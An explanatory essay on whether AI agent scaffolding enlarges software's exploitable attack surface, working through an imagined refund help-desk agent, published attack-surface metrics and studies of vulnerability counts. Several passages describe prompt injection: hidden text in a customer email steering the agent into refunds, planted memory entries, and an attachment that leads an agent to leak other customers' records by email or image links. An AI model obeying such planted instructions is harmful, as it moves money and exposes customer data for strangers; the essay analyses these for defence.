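# Does adding AI scaffolding to software enlarge its exploitable attack surface?

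## What is an attack surface, and what does AI scaffolding add to a program?

A program's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can send data into it or get data out of it. The glossary entry *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A login page is part of the attack surface, and so is a file that the program reads at start-up if an attacker can write to that file.

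Developers now build large language models into a lot of software. A model alone only turns text into text. To do more, it needs AI scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that feeds it data, stores its state and carries out its requests. A model with scaffolding that lets it choose and take actions over several steps is an agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent in nearly the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. These additions clearly bring new kinds of attack, but it is much less clear how far they raise the number of flaws an attacker can exploit.

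### One email through a help desk

An imaginary shop has a help-desk web application. Customers email a support address, and employees log in, read the message, look up the customer and, if the complaint is fair, press a button to issue a refund. The shop then adds an AI agent that can read incoming email, search customer records and issue refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken, attaches a PDF receipt and asks for a refund.

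The email first reaches a mail connector, new code that logs in to the support mailbox and downloads whatever has arrived. The connector needs a credential for the mailbox and two packages that the old application didn't need, one to convert the message's HTML to plain text and another to extract text from the PDF. Any stranger can now send text that enters the program without an employee reading it first.

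Next, the scaffolding retrieves passages that may help with the answer, such as the refund policy and old tickets about kettles. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of agent security (Dehghantanha, 2026), describes the usual design. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers called an embedding, finds stored passages with similar embeddings, and adds their text to the model's input. So the shop now runs an embedding model and a searchable index, and the agent has permission to read past tickets. Other customers wrote much of the text in those tickets.

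The scaffolding then assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the retrieved passages, the email and a list of the available tools. This shop uses a model that runs on another company's servers, so customer data travels along a new path and the application holds one more secret key. The model returns text, which may be a draft reply or a request to run a tool, such as a customer search with the order number filled in.

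A tool wrapper carries out the request. It is code that lets a model call a function, program or outside service. The shop has written two: one turns the model's request into a database query, and the other passes an order number and an amount to the payment service. The first uses a database account that can read every customer record, and the second uses a payment credential that can move money. The developers could have connected both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tool wrappers and data sources, which would add the code that implements the protocol. The search result goes back into the prompt, the model requests the refund, the wrapper pays it, and the loop continues until the model makes no more requests.

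Last, the agent saves its state by writing a summary on the ticket and a line in its memory, which it will read when the same customer writes again. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues had already pointed out in 2007, in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, that an attacker can send data into a system indirectly, by writing to a file that the system later reads. An attacker can do the same with an email that plants a sentence in the agent's memory, which the agent reads later.

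Most software teams would not write all this themselves. They would start from an agent framework, a reusable library or platform for building agents, and add other packages around it. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of flaws in the software around language models, maps that stack. Its examples include LangChain for chaining model calls together, LiteLLM for reaching many models through a single gateway, Haystack for retrieval and Composio for calling outside services.

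### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the public record

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security rules. An exploit is the input or program that does so. If the shop's customer-search wrapper pastes the model's text straight into a database query, that is a vulnerability, of a kind web programmers have known about for decades. An exploit for it would be an email that gets the model to pass along a string that makes the database return every customer's record. Here, a flaw counts as exploitable only if a real attacker can reach and use it in the software as the shop has deployed it. If the agent handled messages only from employees, the flaw would still be in the code, but an outsider couldn't use it.

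The email could also carry a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. For example, a sentence in white letters on a white background might tell the agent that this customer is approved for refunds on all past orders. The refunds would then go out even if both wrappers were free of ordinary programming errors. Dehghantanha separates direct injection, where the attacker addresses the model, from indirect injection, where the instruction is in content the agent fetches, such as a web page, a PDF or an email.

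NIST distinguishes these two kinds of risk. One kind, such as faulty authentication or bad memory management, is common to agents and other software. The other comes with the model: hostile data during training or use, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. The help desk has acquired both kinds, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

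Most of the available numbers come from public records of vulnerabilities. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Organisations authorised to assign CVEs, often the product's supplier, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability in a named product or package, with or without a CVE. GitHub sorts the advisories in its database into those its staff have reviewed, those imported automatically from the US National Vulnerability Database, and those about malware (*Global security advisories*).

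Several of the assignment rules affect what a count of CVEs can show about AI:

- Products that were never publicly available should get no CVE. The shop's own wrappers, written for one company and never released, would probably leave no trace in the catalogue however bad they were.
- Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one CVE. A flaw in a popular agent framework is a single entry whether ten companies run it or ten thousand.
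- The type of technology, AI included, cannot be the sole ground for deciding whether to assign an entry. A prompt-injection flaw in a released product can therefore qualify, if it breaks a security policy.

### Flaws present, ways in, and attacks that succeed

Discussions of AI and security often conflate the number of flaws in the software, the number of entry points an attacker can reach, and the number of attacks that succeed, even though one can rise while another falls.

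Suppose the shop's old refund screen was a tangle of code with a dozen flaws, open only to employees on the office network. The shop deletes it and gives the job to the agent, whose refund wrapper is fifty clean lines. The program now has fewer flaws but more ways in, because anyone with an email address can send text that may influence a payment. The number of successful attacks might rise or fall, depending on how easily the model follows instructions from strangers and how closely someone watches the refunds. Other changes to the help desk would affect flaws, ways in and successful attacks differently.

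| Hypothetical change | Flaws present | Ways in | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers install a flawed PDF package but leave attachments switched off | Up | Same | Same |
| The shop opens the agent to a web chat as well as email | Same, if the chat code is sound | Up | Probably up |
| An employee must approve every refund | Same | Same | Down |
| Someone publishes a working exploit for the mail parser | Same | Same | Up |

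According to Manadhata and colleagues, a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities, and few vulnerabilities do not imply a small surface. They take a larger surface to mean that an attacker will need less effort to exploit whatever flaws exist and will do more damage with them, and their formal metric quantifies this idea. The easiest entry point is not always the one that allows the most damage. Albanese illustrates this in *An Attack Volume Metric* with a thief after gold in a house with a front entrance and a garage door. The garage is easier to force, so a defender looking only at entrances would strengthen it first, but the layout inside may make the front door the greater concern. At the help desk, tricking the agent into quoting the wrong opening hours may be the easiest attack, but the refund wrapper gives access to money.

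In real software, too, a flaw does not always lead to a successful attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single bug rated high or critical is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker must chain several exploits to get through its layers of defence. Mozilla's engineers generally assume that any such bug might be exploitable with enough effort, rather than building exploits to find out which ones are. This policy is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it makes a count of high-severity bugs a poor guide to how many an attacker could have used.

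Across the industry, far more flaws are reported than attackers are known to use. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported figures from the company's threat intelligence group showing that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, the group counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by roughly two-thirds, but from a small base. These figures count exploited flaws rather than attacks, and several groups can exploit the same flaw. For example, one flaw in BeyondTrust software was discovered through an AI research agent, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven.

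### Counts follow the searching

A public count records flaws that someone looked for, found and reported. More searching raises it even when the software has not changed.

Firefox shows clearly that the number of security bugs fixed each month doesn't measure how vulnerable a program is. Through 2025 Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, after its engineers had built a system in which AI models search for bugs and write test cases to prove them. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20, so both were already there when the monthly totals were low. Each fix left Firefox with one flaw fewer, even though the rising total could suggest that the browser was becoming more vulnerable.

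Counting CVEs can also be misleading because one CVE can cover many bugs. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff, and in Firefox 150 three CVEs covered 316 of them. Three other bugs, which the AI company Anthropic had reported earlier, each got their own CVE, so a count of CVEs would treat the 316 bugs and the three as equal.

Vulnerability counts for AI software also depend on how hard people look. Wang and colleagues began with 597 candidate vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024. Two-thirds of them (397) came from huntr, a site that specialises in AI and machine-learning software and pays people who find flaws in it. The flaws are real, but a comparison between those projects and an accounting library that nobody has been paid to examine would partly reflect the payments. Conversely, an agent framework released last month may have no CVEs only because nobody has examined it.

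The CVE totals for 2026 are therefore weak evidence about AI scaffolding. Greig also reported that the year had more than 67,000 new CVEs by late September, and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Some of that growth may come from new AI components and AI-written code, but some certainly comes from AI tools finding old flaws in old software, as at Mozilla, and the total does not separate these sources.

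### Four routes by which AI changes the total

The help desk's most visible attack route is its runtime layer, which consists of the connector, prompt assembly, model, wrappers and memory that run whenever an email arrives. Dehghantanha argues that agents have a "hybrid attack surface", in which model failures add to traditional software flaws. The two can combine in the runtime layer, where a wrapper with a conventional flaw now takes its input from a model that strangers can influence.

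Dependencies are another route of attack. The shop chose its agent framework, but the framework needs other packages, which need others in turn. These are transitive dependencies, meaning packages that a program uses only because another package needs them. The shop's developers may never have heard of most of them. Whether a flaw in one matters depends on reachability, meaning whether the program can run the vulnerable code.

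AI can also write a program's code, even if the finished product contains no model. The shop's developers might have asked a coding agent for the refund wrapper and reviewed the result carefully, or they might have described what they wanted and accepted the code with little review, a practice known as vibe coding. Either way, the fair comparison is with the code the same developers would have written by hand in the time they had.

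The remaining route can lower the total, because developers use AI to find and fix flaws in the help desk and the packages it depends on. But attackers can use similar tools. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports the view of a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. Two months later, Google's analysts were more concerned. They thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and published notices, and so turn known flaws into working exploits faster. A fix protects the shop only once the shop installs it, and attackers may start working on an exploit as soon as the fix is published.

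Put together, the routes give a simple piece of accounting for any one deployment:

change in exploitable vulnerabilities = R + D + W − F

R is the number of flaws the runtime layer adds, minus those in any old code it replaces. D is the number that arrive through the layer's dependencies. W is the number in the AI-written code minus the number that human-written code would have had in its place, so it can be negative. F is the number that AI tools found and the development team has patched. Each flaw should go under only one heading, since a bug in an AI-written package that the framework pulls in could otherwise count twice. R also has to include prompt injection, which is hard to count because a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources doesn't divide into separate flaws the way parser bugs do.

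A fair comparison needs two versions of a program that do the same job, one with AI components and one without, and equally capable people searching both equally hard. Evidence could then show whether the version with AI leaves an attacker more vulnerabilities to reach and use in the running software, after subtracting the flaws that AI helped remove. Equal searching rarely happens outside an experiment, so most studies need some statistical correction for it. The version without AI can also be exploited. For example, the employee who read every email at the old help desk could be persuaded to give a refund by a convincing lie about a broken kettle.

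## How is attack surface measured, and must an added layer enlarge it?

Writers on agent security often assume that an agent enlarges a program's attack surface. Dehghantanha writes that agents enlarge it "vastly". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it grows with the product of the tools, memory and credentials added, not with their sum. These claims are hard to check, partly because the term is used so loosely. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that use it and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions they did find fell into six themes. A few researchers have measured attack surface, mostly for operating systems and servers, and long before language models had access to email. Their methods still apply reasonably well to the help desk.

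### Counting opportunities on Windows

Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 features of Windows that attackers were likely to use, such as open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone may overwrite. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, extended the list to 20 and scored a system by adding up a weight for every instance of each feature. An open socket adds 1.0. A service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Disabling a default service with administrator rights therefore lowers the score by 2.1.

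Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3. After the researchers followed Microsoft's security checklist by disabling services, deleting accounts and tightening permissions, the same system scored 395.4. Windows 2000 dropped from 342.2 to 305.1 after the same process. Code Red, a worm that spread through the web server, did not infect machines locked down this way. That fits the scores, but it is anecdotal evidence from a few configurations and doesn't test the metric.

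Installing the web server raised the attack surface score of Windows NT 4.0 greatly, but that of Windows Server 2003 only slightly. The effect of the same kind of addition depended on what the vendor switched on along with it.

Howard and colleagues warn against relying heavily on a single total. Two systems can have the same total when one has many open sockets and the other has many weak accounts, although an attacker would approach them quite differently. They also reject comparisons between Windows and Linux, and recommend comparing versions of one system that face the same threats. A help desk before and after an upgrade nearly meets that condition, but the upgrade changes who can attack it. Employees used the old refund screen, whereas the agent reads mail from strangers.

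Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a similar count for agents. At each step of a task, they add up the weights of the tools visible to the model. A read-only tool counts 0, a tool that makes reversible changes counts 1, and a tool that sends, deletes or pays counts 4. At the help desk, customer search would score 0, refunds 4 and sending a reply 4. Hiding the refund tool until an employee has confirmed the claim would cut the score from 8 to 4 without removing any code.

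The weight of 4 is somewhat arbitrary. Iyer and Babu describe it as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would do that too. They say the ordering matters more than the value. A bigger problem is that tools can be riskier in combination than separately. Customer search scores zero, but an agent that can search records and send email can send one customer's address to another. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that risk can depend on the sequence of tools and that their weights don't capture this.

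### Manadhata and Wing's metric

Howard's list came from experience with Windows, so it gives no rule for deciding what to count in a different program. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing supplied one, first in reports with colleagues and then in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They start from the data that crosses a program's boundary and count three kinds of resource:

- **Entry and exit points** are the program's methods (its individual routines) that receive data from outside or send data out. A method is a direct entry point if it takes the data in itself, and an indirect one if another method passes the data on to it.
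- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the program, such as a network socket.
- **Untrusted data items** are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that the program reads or writes and that a user can also reach.

A plain count would treat a routine with full control of the machine like one that can only display the time. Manadhata and Wing therefore give each resource a damage potential-effort ratio. The numerator stands for the harm an attacker could do with the resource, and the denominator for the work of getting the access needed to use it. For a method, the numerator depends on the privilege with which it runs and the denominator on the access rights a caller must have. For channels and data items, the numerator depends on the protocol or the type of data. The attack surface measurement is then three sums:

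⟨ sum of ratios over methods, sum of ratios over channels, sum of ratios over data items ⟩

Their worked example compares two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, each with roughly 33,000 lines of relevant code. They assign 5 to root privilege, which gives full control of the machine, 4 to Cyrus's own special account and 3 to the privilege of an ordinary logged-in user. For access, they assign 1 to a method that anyone can call without logging in, 3 to one that needs a login and 4 to one that needs an administrator's login. Courier has 45 entry and exit points that run as root before login, 31 that run as root after login, and 141 that run with a logged-in user's privilege after login. The sum for its methods is

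45 × (5/1) + 31 × (5/3) + 141 × (3/3) = 417.67

The 45 points open to anyone make up about a fifth of the count but more than half of the score. The full measurements below use the same procedure.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 417.67 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 343.00 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Cyrus has the smaller surface in methods and data, but Courier has the smaller one in channels because Cyrus opens an extra network port on which users edit their mail filters. Neither has the smaller surface overall, so Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the administrator, who would pick Cyrus if worried about an attacker gaining control of the machine, or Courier if worried about open ports.

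The warning against reading a large surface as a sign of many vulnerabilities applies to Courier too, since the calculation doesn't include checking whether the code is correct. A smaller surface can, however, put an existing flaw out of reach. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) gives the example of a memory error in Firefox's code for an old encryption protocol. Firefox 1.5 and Firefox 2.0 both contained the error, but attacks on it did not work against version 2.0, whose attack surface Mozilla had reduced.

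### When an addition must enlarge the surface

Manadhata and Wing's Theorem 1 covers the simplest case. If one program has every method, channel and data item that another has, plus at least one more, and the two are otherwise equal, then the set of potential attacks on the first program is larger. An attacker can still try everything that could be tried against the smaller program, and can also try to use the extra resource. So if the shop leaves its old help desk exactly as it was and installs an agent beside it, the attack surface grows. This holds whatever weights are chosen, because every new resource adds a positive amount.

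But if the agent replaces part of the old application, each version has methods that the other lacks, so the theorem gives no ordering. The comparison then depends on the weights given to what was removed and what was added, such as a deleted refund screen and a new mail connector.

The condition that everything else stays equal is also hard to meet. The shop's old tickets were in the database before the agent was added, but they were only text on an employee's screen. Once the agent retrieves them for its prompts, a sentence that a customer wrote two years ago can influence a payment. The upgrade has made existing data more dangerous, and anyone who scored only the new components would miss that change.

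An added component can lower the score under some metrics. In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe describe an application by 22 numbers and combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Most features raise the result. File uploads count 8, scripts loaded from another company's site count 7, and the application's own scripts count 5. But missing or broken input validation counts 10, so adding a working validation layer reduces the total.

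The same metric could miss the help-desk agent altogether, because the agent works from a mailbox and Heumann and colleagues measure what an outsider can observe through a web browser. They deliberately leave out differences in the systems behind the web server. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the shop's attack surface grew, simply because they used different published metrics.

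### Scoring the help desk

Manadhata and Wing's weights are more informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop's old application has twenty methods that send or receive data. Employees must log in to use any of them, and all run with ordinary user privilege, so each scores 3/3 and the total is 20.

The agent brings four more. Two of them, the mail connector's download routine and the attachment reader, handle whatever a stranger sends. The other two are the customer-search and refund wrappers, which work only after the agent has logged in to the database or the payment service. If the developers run all four at the highest privilege, the total becomes

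20 + 2 × (5/1) + 2 × (5/3) = 33.3

Four methods have raised the score by two-thirds, and the two that strangers can reach account for three-quarters of the increase. Giving all four only ordinary privilege brings the total down:

20 + 2 × (3/1) + 2 × (3/3) = 28

Now suppose the agent does its job well enough for the shop to delete ten of the old methods as well:

10 + 2 × (3/1) + 2 × (3/3) = 18

The help desk's score fell after it gained an AI layer, so an added layer doesn't have to enlarge the measured attack surface if it replaces enough of the old application and runs with modest privilege. But strangers, who had no way into the old application, now have two. The total doesn't show this because removing ten employee-only screens lowered the score by more than those two entry points raised it.

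The example also leaves out the other two sums, which would probably both rise because the agent needs a connection to the model provider and its memory is stored data that customers can influence. Deleting old screens wouldn't offset the new connection if the remaining screens still use the same web port. The full result would then be mixed, as it was for Courier and Cyrus.

### How far to trust the score

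In their 2011 paper, Manadhata and Wing checked their approach against real vulnerabilities. Using 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins, they tested how the attributes they measure, such as privilege and access rights, related to the severity Microsoft had assigned. They also expected a patch that fixes a vulnerability to usually reduce the measurement. This was true of 8 of 12 relevant patches for Firefox and 7 of 10 for ProFTPD, a file-transfer server.

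This is moderate support. Seven of the 22 patches closed a vulnerability without reducing the measurement, as one would expect when a developer corrects a length check inside a method that the same callers can still reach. The severity ratings are the vendor's judgement, not a record of attacks. Neither test compares how often attackers break into programs with large and small scores, which is the comparison the help desk would need.

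The weights are another weakness. Manadhata and colleagues call the choice of values subjective, and in 2007 they tested how changing the values affected a comparison of two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. They varied the gap between successive privilege levels and the gap between successive access levels. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD had the smaller surface, at 349.7 against 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, it had the larger surface, at 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. The two servers have almost the same number of entry and exit points, so their ranking depends on the weights. Courier had a larger surface than Cyrus under nearly all the weights they tried, because it has many more entry and exit points.

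The help-desk scores divide in the same way. The rise from 20 to 33.3 comes from pure addition, so the score would rise under any positive weights. The fall from 20 to 18 depends on the login weight. If the shop decides that an employee login is a stronger barrier and assigns it 5 instead of 3, the old application scores 12 and the slimmed-down version with the agent scores 13.2, so the agent enlarges the surface. The result reverses above a login weight of 4, and the metric doesn't show whether the right value is above or below that.

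### Text that passes through the model

The definition of attack surface includes indirect entry points, but the measurements largely omit them. Manadhata and colleagues had no tool that could automatically trace data between methods. In 2007 they identified only the indirect entry points reachable from each mail server's main routine, and none for the file-transfer servers. They described the results as under-approximations. The 2011 figures for the mail servers cover only direct points.

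Even a few indirect points can matter. The 2007 report lists 12 for Courier, 11 of which run as root before login. Adding them to the calculation above raises Courier's score for methods by 56, from 417.67 to 473.67. (The report prints the total as 522.00, which doesn't match its own terms.)

*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) criticised the metric for missing the flow of data inside a program and for relying on expert judgement, and proposed using crash reports instead. When a program crashes, the computer can record the chain of routines that were running, known as a stack trace. Theisen and colleagues counted all code that appeared in a stack trace as part of the attack surface, reasoning that a user's activity had evidently reached it. In Windows 8, this method selected 48.4% of the binaries (compiled program files), which contained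 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Some of this overlap may arise because many of the crashes came from Microsoft's own security testing, which also uncovers vulnerabilities.

Neither approach works well when a language model is in the middle of the program. In ordinary code, an engineer can in principle trace a customer's text from the routine that receives it to the routine that uses it. At the help desk, the model receives the email along with a lot of other text and outputs a request to refund a certain amount on a certain order. No line of code copies the customer's sentence into the refund wrapper. If the wrapper crashed, the stack trace would show the scaffolding calling it, but probably nothing about the email that led the model to request the refund.

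The wrapper plausibly is an indirect entry point by Manadhata and Wing's definition, though, because a stranger's data reaches it through the model in altered form. The example above gave both wrappers an access value of 3 because the agent has to log in to use them, but an attacker only has to get an agent that is already logged in to use them for him. If anyone with an email address can do that, the access value should be 1, and the scores change as follows.

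| Version of the help desk | Wrappers scored as behind a login | Wrappers scored as open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Old application, no agent | 20 | 20 |
| Agent added, high privilege | 33.3 | 40 |
| Agent added, ordinary privilege | 28 | 32 |
| Agent added, ordinary privilege, ten old methods deleted | 18 | 22 |

The favourable result in the last row disappears. The right figure is presumably somewhere between the two columns, since steering a model takes some effort and doesn't always work. On this scale, the agent version has a smaller attack surface than the old application only if the right access value for steering the model is above 1.5, where 1 means no barrier and 3 means a login. The strength of the barrier has to be tested, since it depends on how well prompt injection works against that particular agent.

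### Distance from a stranger to a payment

Dehghantanha proposes a measure that follows this kind of route directly, called privilege-escalation distance. It starts from a diagram of the system in which each stage is a point and each arrow shows that one stage can influence another. Some points are untrusted inputs and some are privileged actions. The distance is the number of arrows on the shortest route between the two kinds:

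PED = the minimum of dist(u, π), over every untrusted input u and every privileged action π

Each arrow counts as one unless the analyst specifies otherwise, and the diagram stays fixed for a given deployment. A higher number is supposed to mean that the attacker faces more barriers.

At the help desk, the shortest route to a refund runs from the email through the connector, the prompt, the model and the refund wrapper to the payment, a distance of five arrows. Tracing this route shows that a stranger can reach the refund wrapper, which a count of direct entry points missed. But the distance is five for all three versions in the table that have an agent. Lowering the wrappers' privilege or deleting ten employee screens doesn't change the distance.

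Requiring an employee to approve each refund would add a stage and raise the distance to six. A logging routine that copies the model's request to a file and passes it along unchanged would do the same. The measure counts each step as a barrier, but many steps in agent scaffolding only move text from one place to another.

Comparing the agent with the old help desk is harder still, because the result depends on whether the diagram includes the employee, and neither result seems right. If the diagram includes only software, no route led from a customer's email to a payment, so the old distance was infinite and the agent has cut it to five arrows. If it includes the employee, the old route had only three arrows, from the email to the employee, then to the refund screen, then to the payment. The agent's longer route then makes it appear safer than a person who read every complaint.

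Privilege-escalation distance does agree with Theorem 1 in one respect. Adding a new inbox or tool without removing anything can shorten the shortest route but never lengthen it. But the measure doesn't count the routes. If three sources of text feed one model that can call four tools, there are twelve possible routes, and a fifth tool adds three more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that the surface grows with the product of the additions, which is probably best read as a claim about the number of possible routes. Read that way, it is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that an attacker could use every route or that the number of vulnerabilities multiplies too.

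*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) considers both the easiest route and the full set of routes, and rates how likely each route is to work instead of counting its steps. Its example resembles the help desk. A developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer support email for a booking service, and a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to obtain other customers' records. The attacker must both steer the model and get the data out. *MATRA* rates each of these goals by its easiest route, then gives the whole attack the likelihood of the harder goal.

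With the default settings, the analysts rated the risk very high, 9 on their scale. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocked one way of sending the data out, but the rating stayed at 9 because the agent could still email the records or put them in the address of an image that the developer's chat program would fetch automatically. The risk fell to moderate, or 3, only when the analysts assumed both a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for such image addresses. The model remained just as easy to steer, because the agent still had to read customers' email.

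The sandbox made the attack surface smaller by removing a route, but it did nothing about the easiest attack. A score that adds up every route would have improved, while a shortest-path measure might not have changed. The ratings rely on expert judgement and coarse scales, and Van hamme and colleagues warn that their method may understate the risk when several moderately difficult routes interact.

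Permissions made a clearer difference in another of their scenarios, where the agent damages booking records by running a faulty database command. Giving the agent a read-only database account cut the risk from 6 to 3. The shop could also make customer search read-only, since it never needs to change a record. The refund wrapper has to move money, but the developers could limit it to repaying the original card, up to the price of the order.

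## Do larger and more complex programs have more vulnerabilities?

An attack surface score counts the ways into a program but doesn't measure whether the code behind them is correct. The number of mistakes depends partly on the amount of code, and any line that the help-desk agent adds could contain one. Researchers have spent about two decades measuring how vulnerabilities accumulate as conventional programs grow, change and age. Larger programs generally have more vulnerabilities, but size is a poor predictor of how many a particular program has.

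### How vulnerabilities scale with code size

A simple model of the relationship is

V = aS^b

V is the number of vulnerabilities and S is the size of the code, usually in thousands of lines. The constant a reflects how flawed the code is at a given size, and b sets how fast V grows as S grows. Dividing both sides by S gives the vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per thousand lines:

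V/S = aS^(b−1)

If b is 1, density is the same at every size, and a program twice as long has twice as many vulnerabilities. If b is below 1, a longer program has more vulnerabilities in total but fewer per line. For example, if b is 0.75, doubling the code multiplies the vulnerabilities by 1.68 and lowers the density by 16%. If b is above 1, density rises with size. That could happen if most flaws came from interactions between parts of a program, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts.

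Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log V = log a + b log S, so an analyst can plot many programs on logarithmic axes and read b as the slope. Suppose a program of 10,000 lines has 5 known vulnerabilities and one of 100,000 lines has 30. The second program is ten times as large and has six times as many vulnerabilities, so b is log 6 / log 10, or about 0.78. Its density is lower, at 0.3 vulnerabilities per thousand lines compared with 0.5 for the first.

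A slope estimated from real data can be biased. Programs with no known vulnerabilities can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and dropping them makes small programs look worse than they are. V also includes only the flaws that people have found, so the slope will be too steep if people search large, popular programs harder.

*A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell, 2021) fitted a regression of this form to 197,726 packages from the main public index of Python code, using a method that can handle packages with a count of zero. It estimated b at 0.75 with size measured in lines and 0.86 with size measured in files. By the first estimate, a package ten times as long as another would have 5.6 times as many problems.

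However, those problems are warnings from an automatic scanner, Bandit, and nobody confirmed that they were vulnerabilities. Bandit looks for risky patterns without following data through the program. One package, PyGGI, produced 2,589 warnings, all about the same habit of silently ignoring errors. Packages of the same length also differ greatly in their number of warnings, and Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that size predicts the count poorly. Their value of b is a reasonable estimate for risky-looking Python code but only a rough guide to exploitable flaws.

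### Adding and deleting code in OpenSSL

Comparing versions of one program avoids some of the differences in how projects report flaws. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) does this for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For four major versions, it measures the net lines of code added and counts the CVEs each introduced.

| OpenSSL version | Released | Net lines added | CVEs introduced | CVEs per thousand lines |
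|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | 2005 | 23,174 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 1.0.0 | 2010 | 15,510 | 12 | 0.77 |
| 1.0.1 | 2012 | 18,766 | 33 | 1.76 |
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | 22,236 | 25 | 1.12 |

Blessing and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between lines added and CVEs, but the figures in the table give 0.4. A correlation of 1 means that the versions rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relationship. With only four versions, neither value is good evidence of a relationship, since a random ordering would reach at least 0.8 about one time in six and at least 0.4 more than one time in three.

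Version 1.0.1 is the exception. It introduced Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's private memory. The discovery of Heartbleed in 2014 led many people to examine OpenSSL, which may partly explain the high count.

The response to Heartbleed provides better evidence. Two groups copied OpenSSL and deleted code they didn't want. The OpenBSD project made LibreSSL, dropping about 60,000 of roughly 269,000 lines, and Google made BoringSSL, dropping about 180,000. Blessing and colleagues then took 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL when the groups copied it but were discovered only later, and checked by hand whether each new library still contained the faulty code.

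| Library | Code removed | Vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 15 of 59 (25%) |
| BoringSSL | 70% | 24 of 59 (41%) |

This is close to an experiment, because the developers who deleted the code didn't know about those flaws. It shows that removing code removes vulnerabilities, but not always in proportion. LibreSSL lost about the same share of its code as of its vulnerabilities. BoringSSL lost 70% of its code but only 41% of its vulnerabilities, so the remaining code had about twice the vulnerability density of the original.

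Google's developers kept the features that the Chromium browser and Android needed and removed others, including old ciphers. One possible reason for the higher vulnerability density is that people search the code in daily use more thoroughly. The comparison also leaves out any flaws that developers later added to either library.

Using official counts would have led to a very different answer. From 2010 to 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database listed 153 CVEs for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Yet 44 of the 59 vulnerabilities affected LibreSSL and 35 affected BoringSSL.

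### Differences between projects

The same comparison of versions gave a weaker result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* compared the number of lines changed in each version with the number of vulnerabilities found within four years of its release. The rank correlation was 0.53, which was not statistically significant with only eight versions. Version 2.9 changed 2.2 million lines and had four vulnerabilities, while version 2.4 changed 0.4 million and had nine.

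Part of this has an ordinary explanation. Some of the apparent changes in version 2.9 were only renamed files. Version 2.4 added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, and security code like this attracts people looking for flaws.

The difference between the projects themselves is bigger. OpenSSL had about 1.2 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines changed, more than 150 times OpenBSD's rate of about 0.007. The two teams counted somewhat differently, and Ozment and Schechter grouped closely related flaws together, but that can't account for most of the gap. In the model, *a* varies so much between projects that it can easily outweigh *S*.

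Vulnerabilities are spread just as unevenly across a whole collection of software. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities reported from 2001 to 2016 in Debian, a version of Linux that comes with tens of thousands of packages. The Linux kernel had 1,303, Firefox 815 and Chromium 496. The counts for the top twenty packages add up to about half the total, while 540 packages had one vulnerability each.

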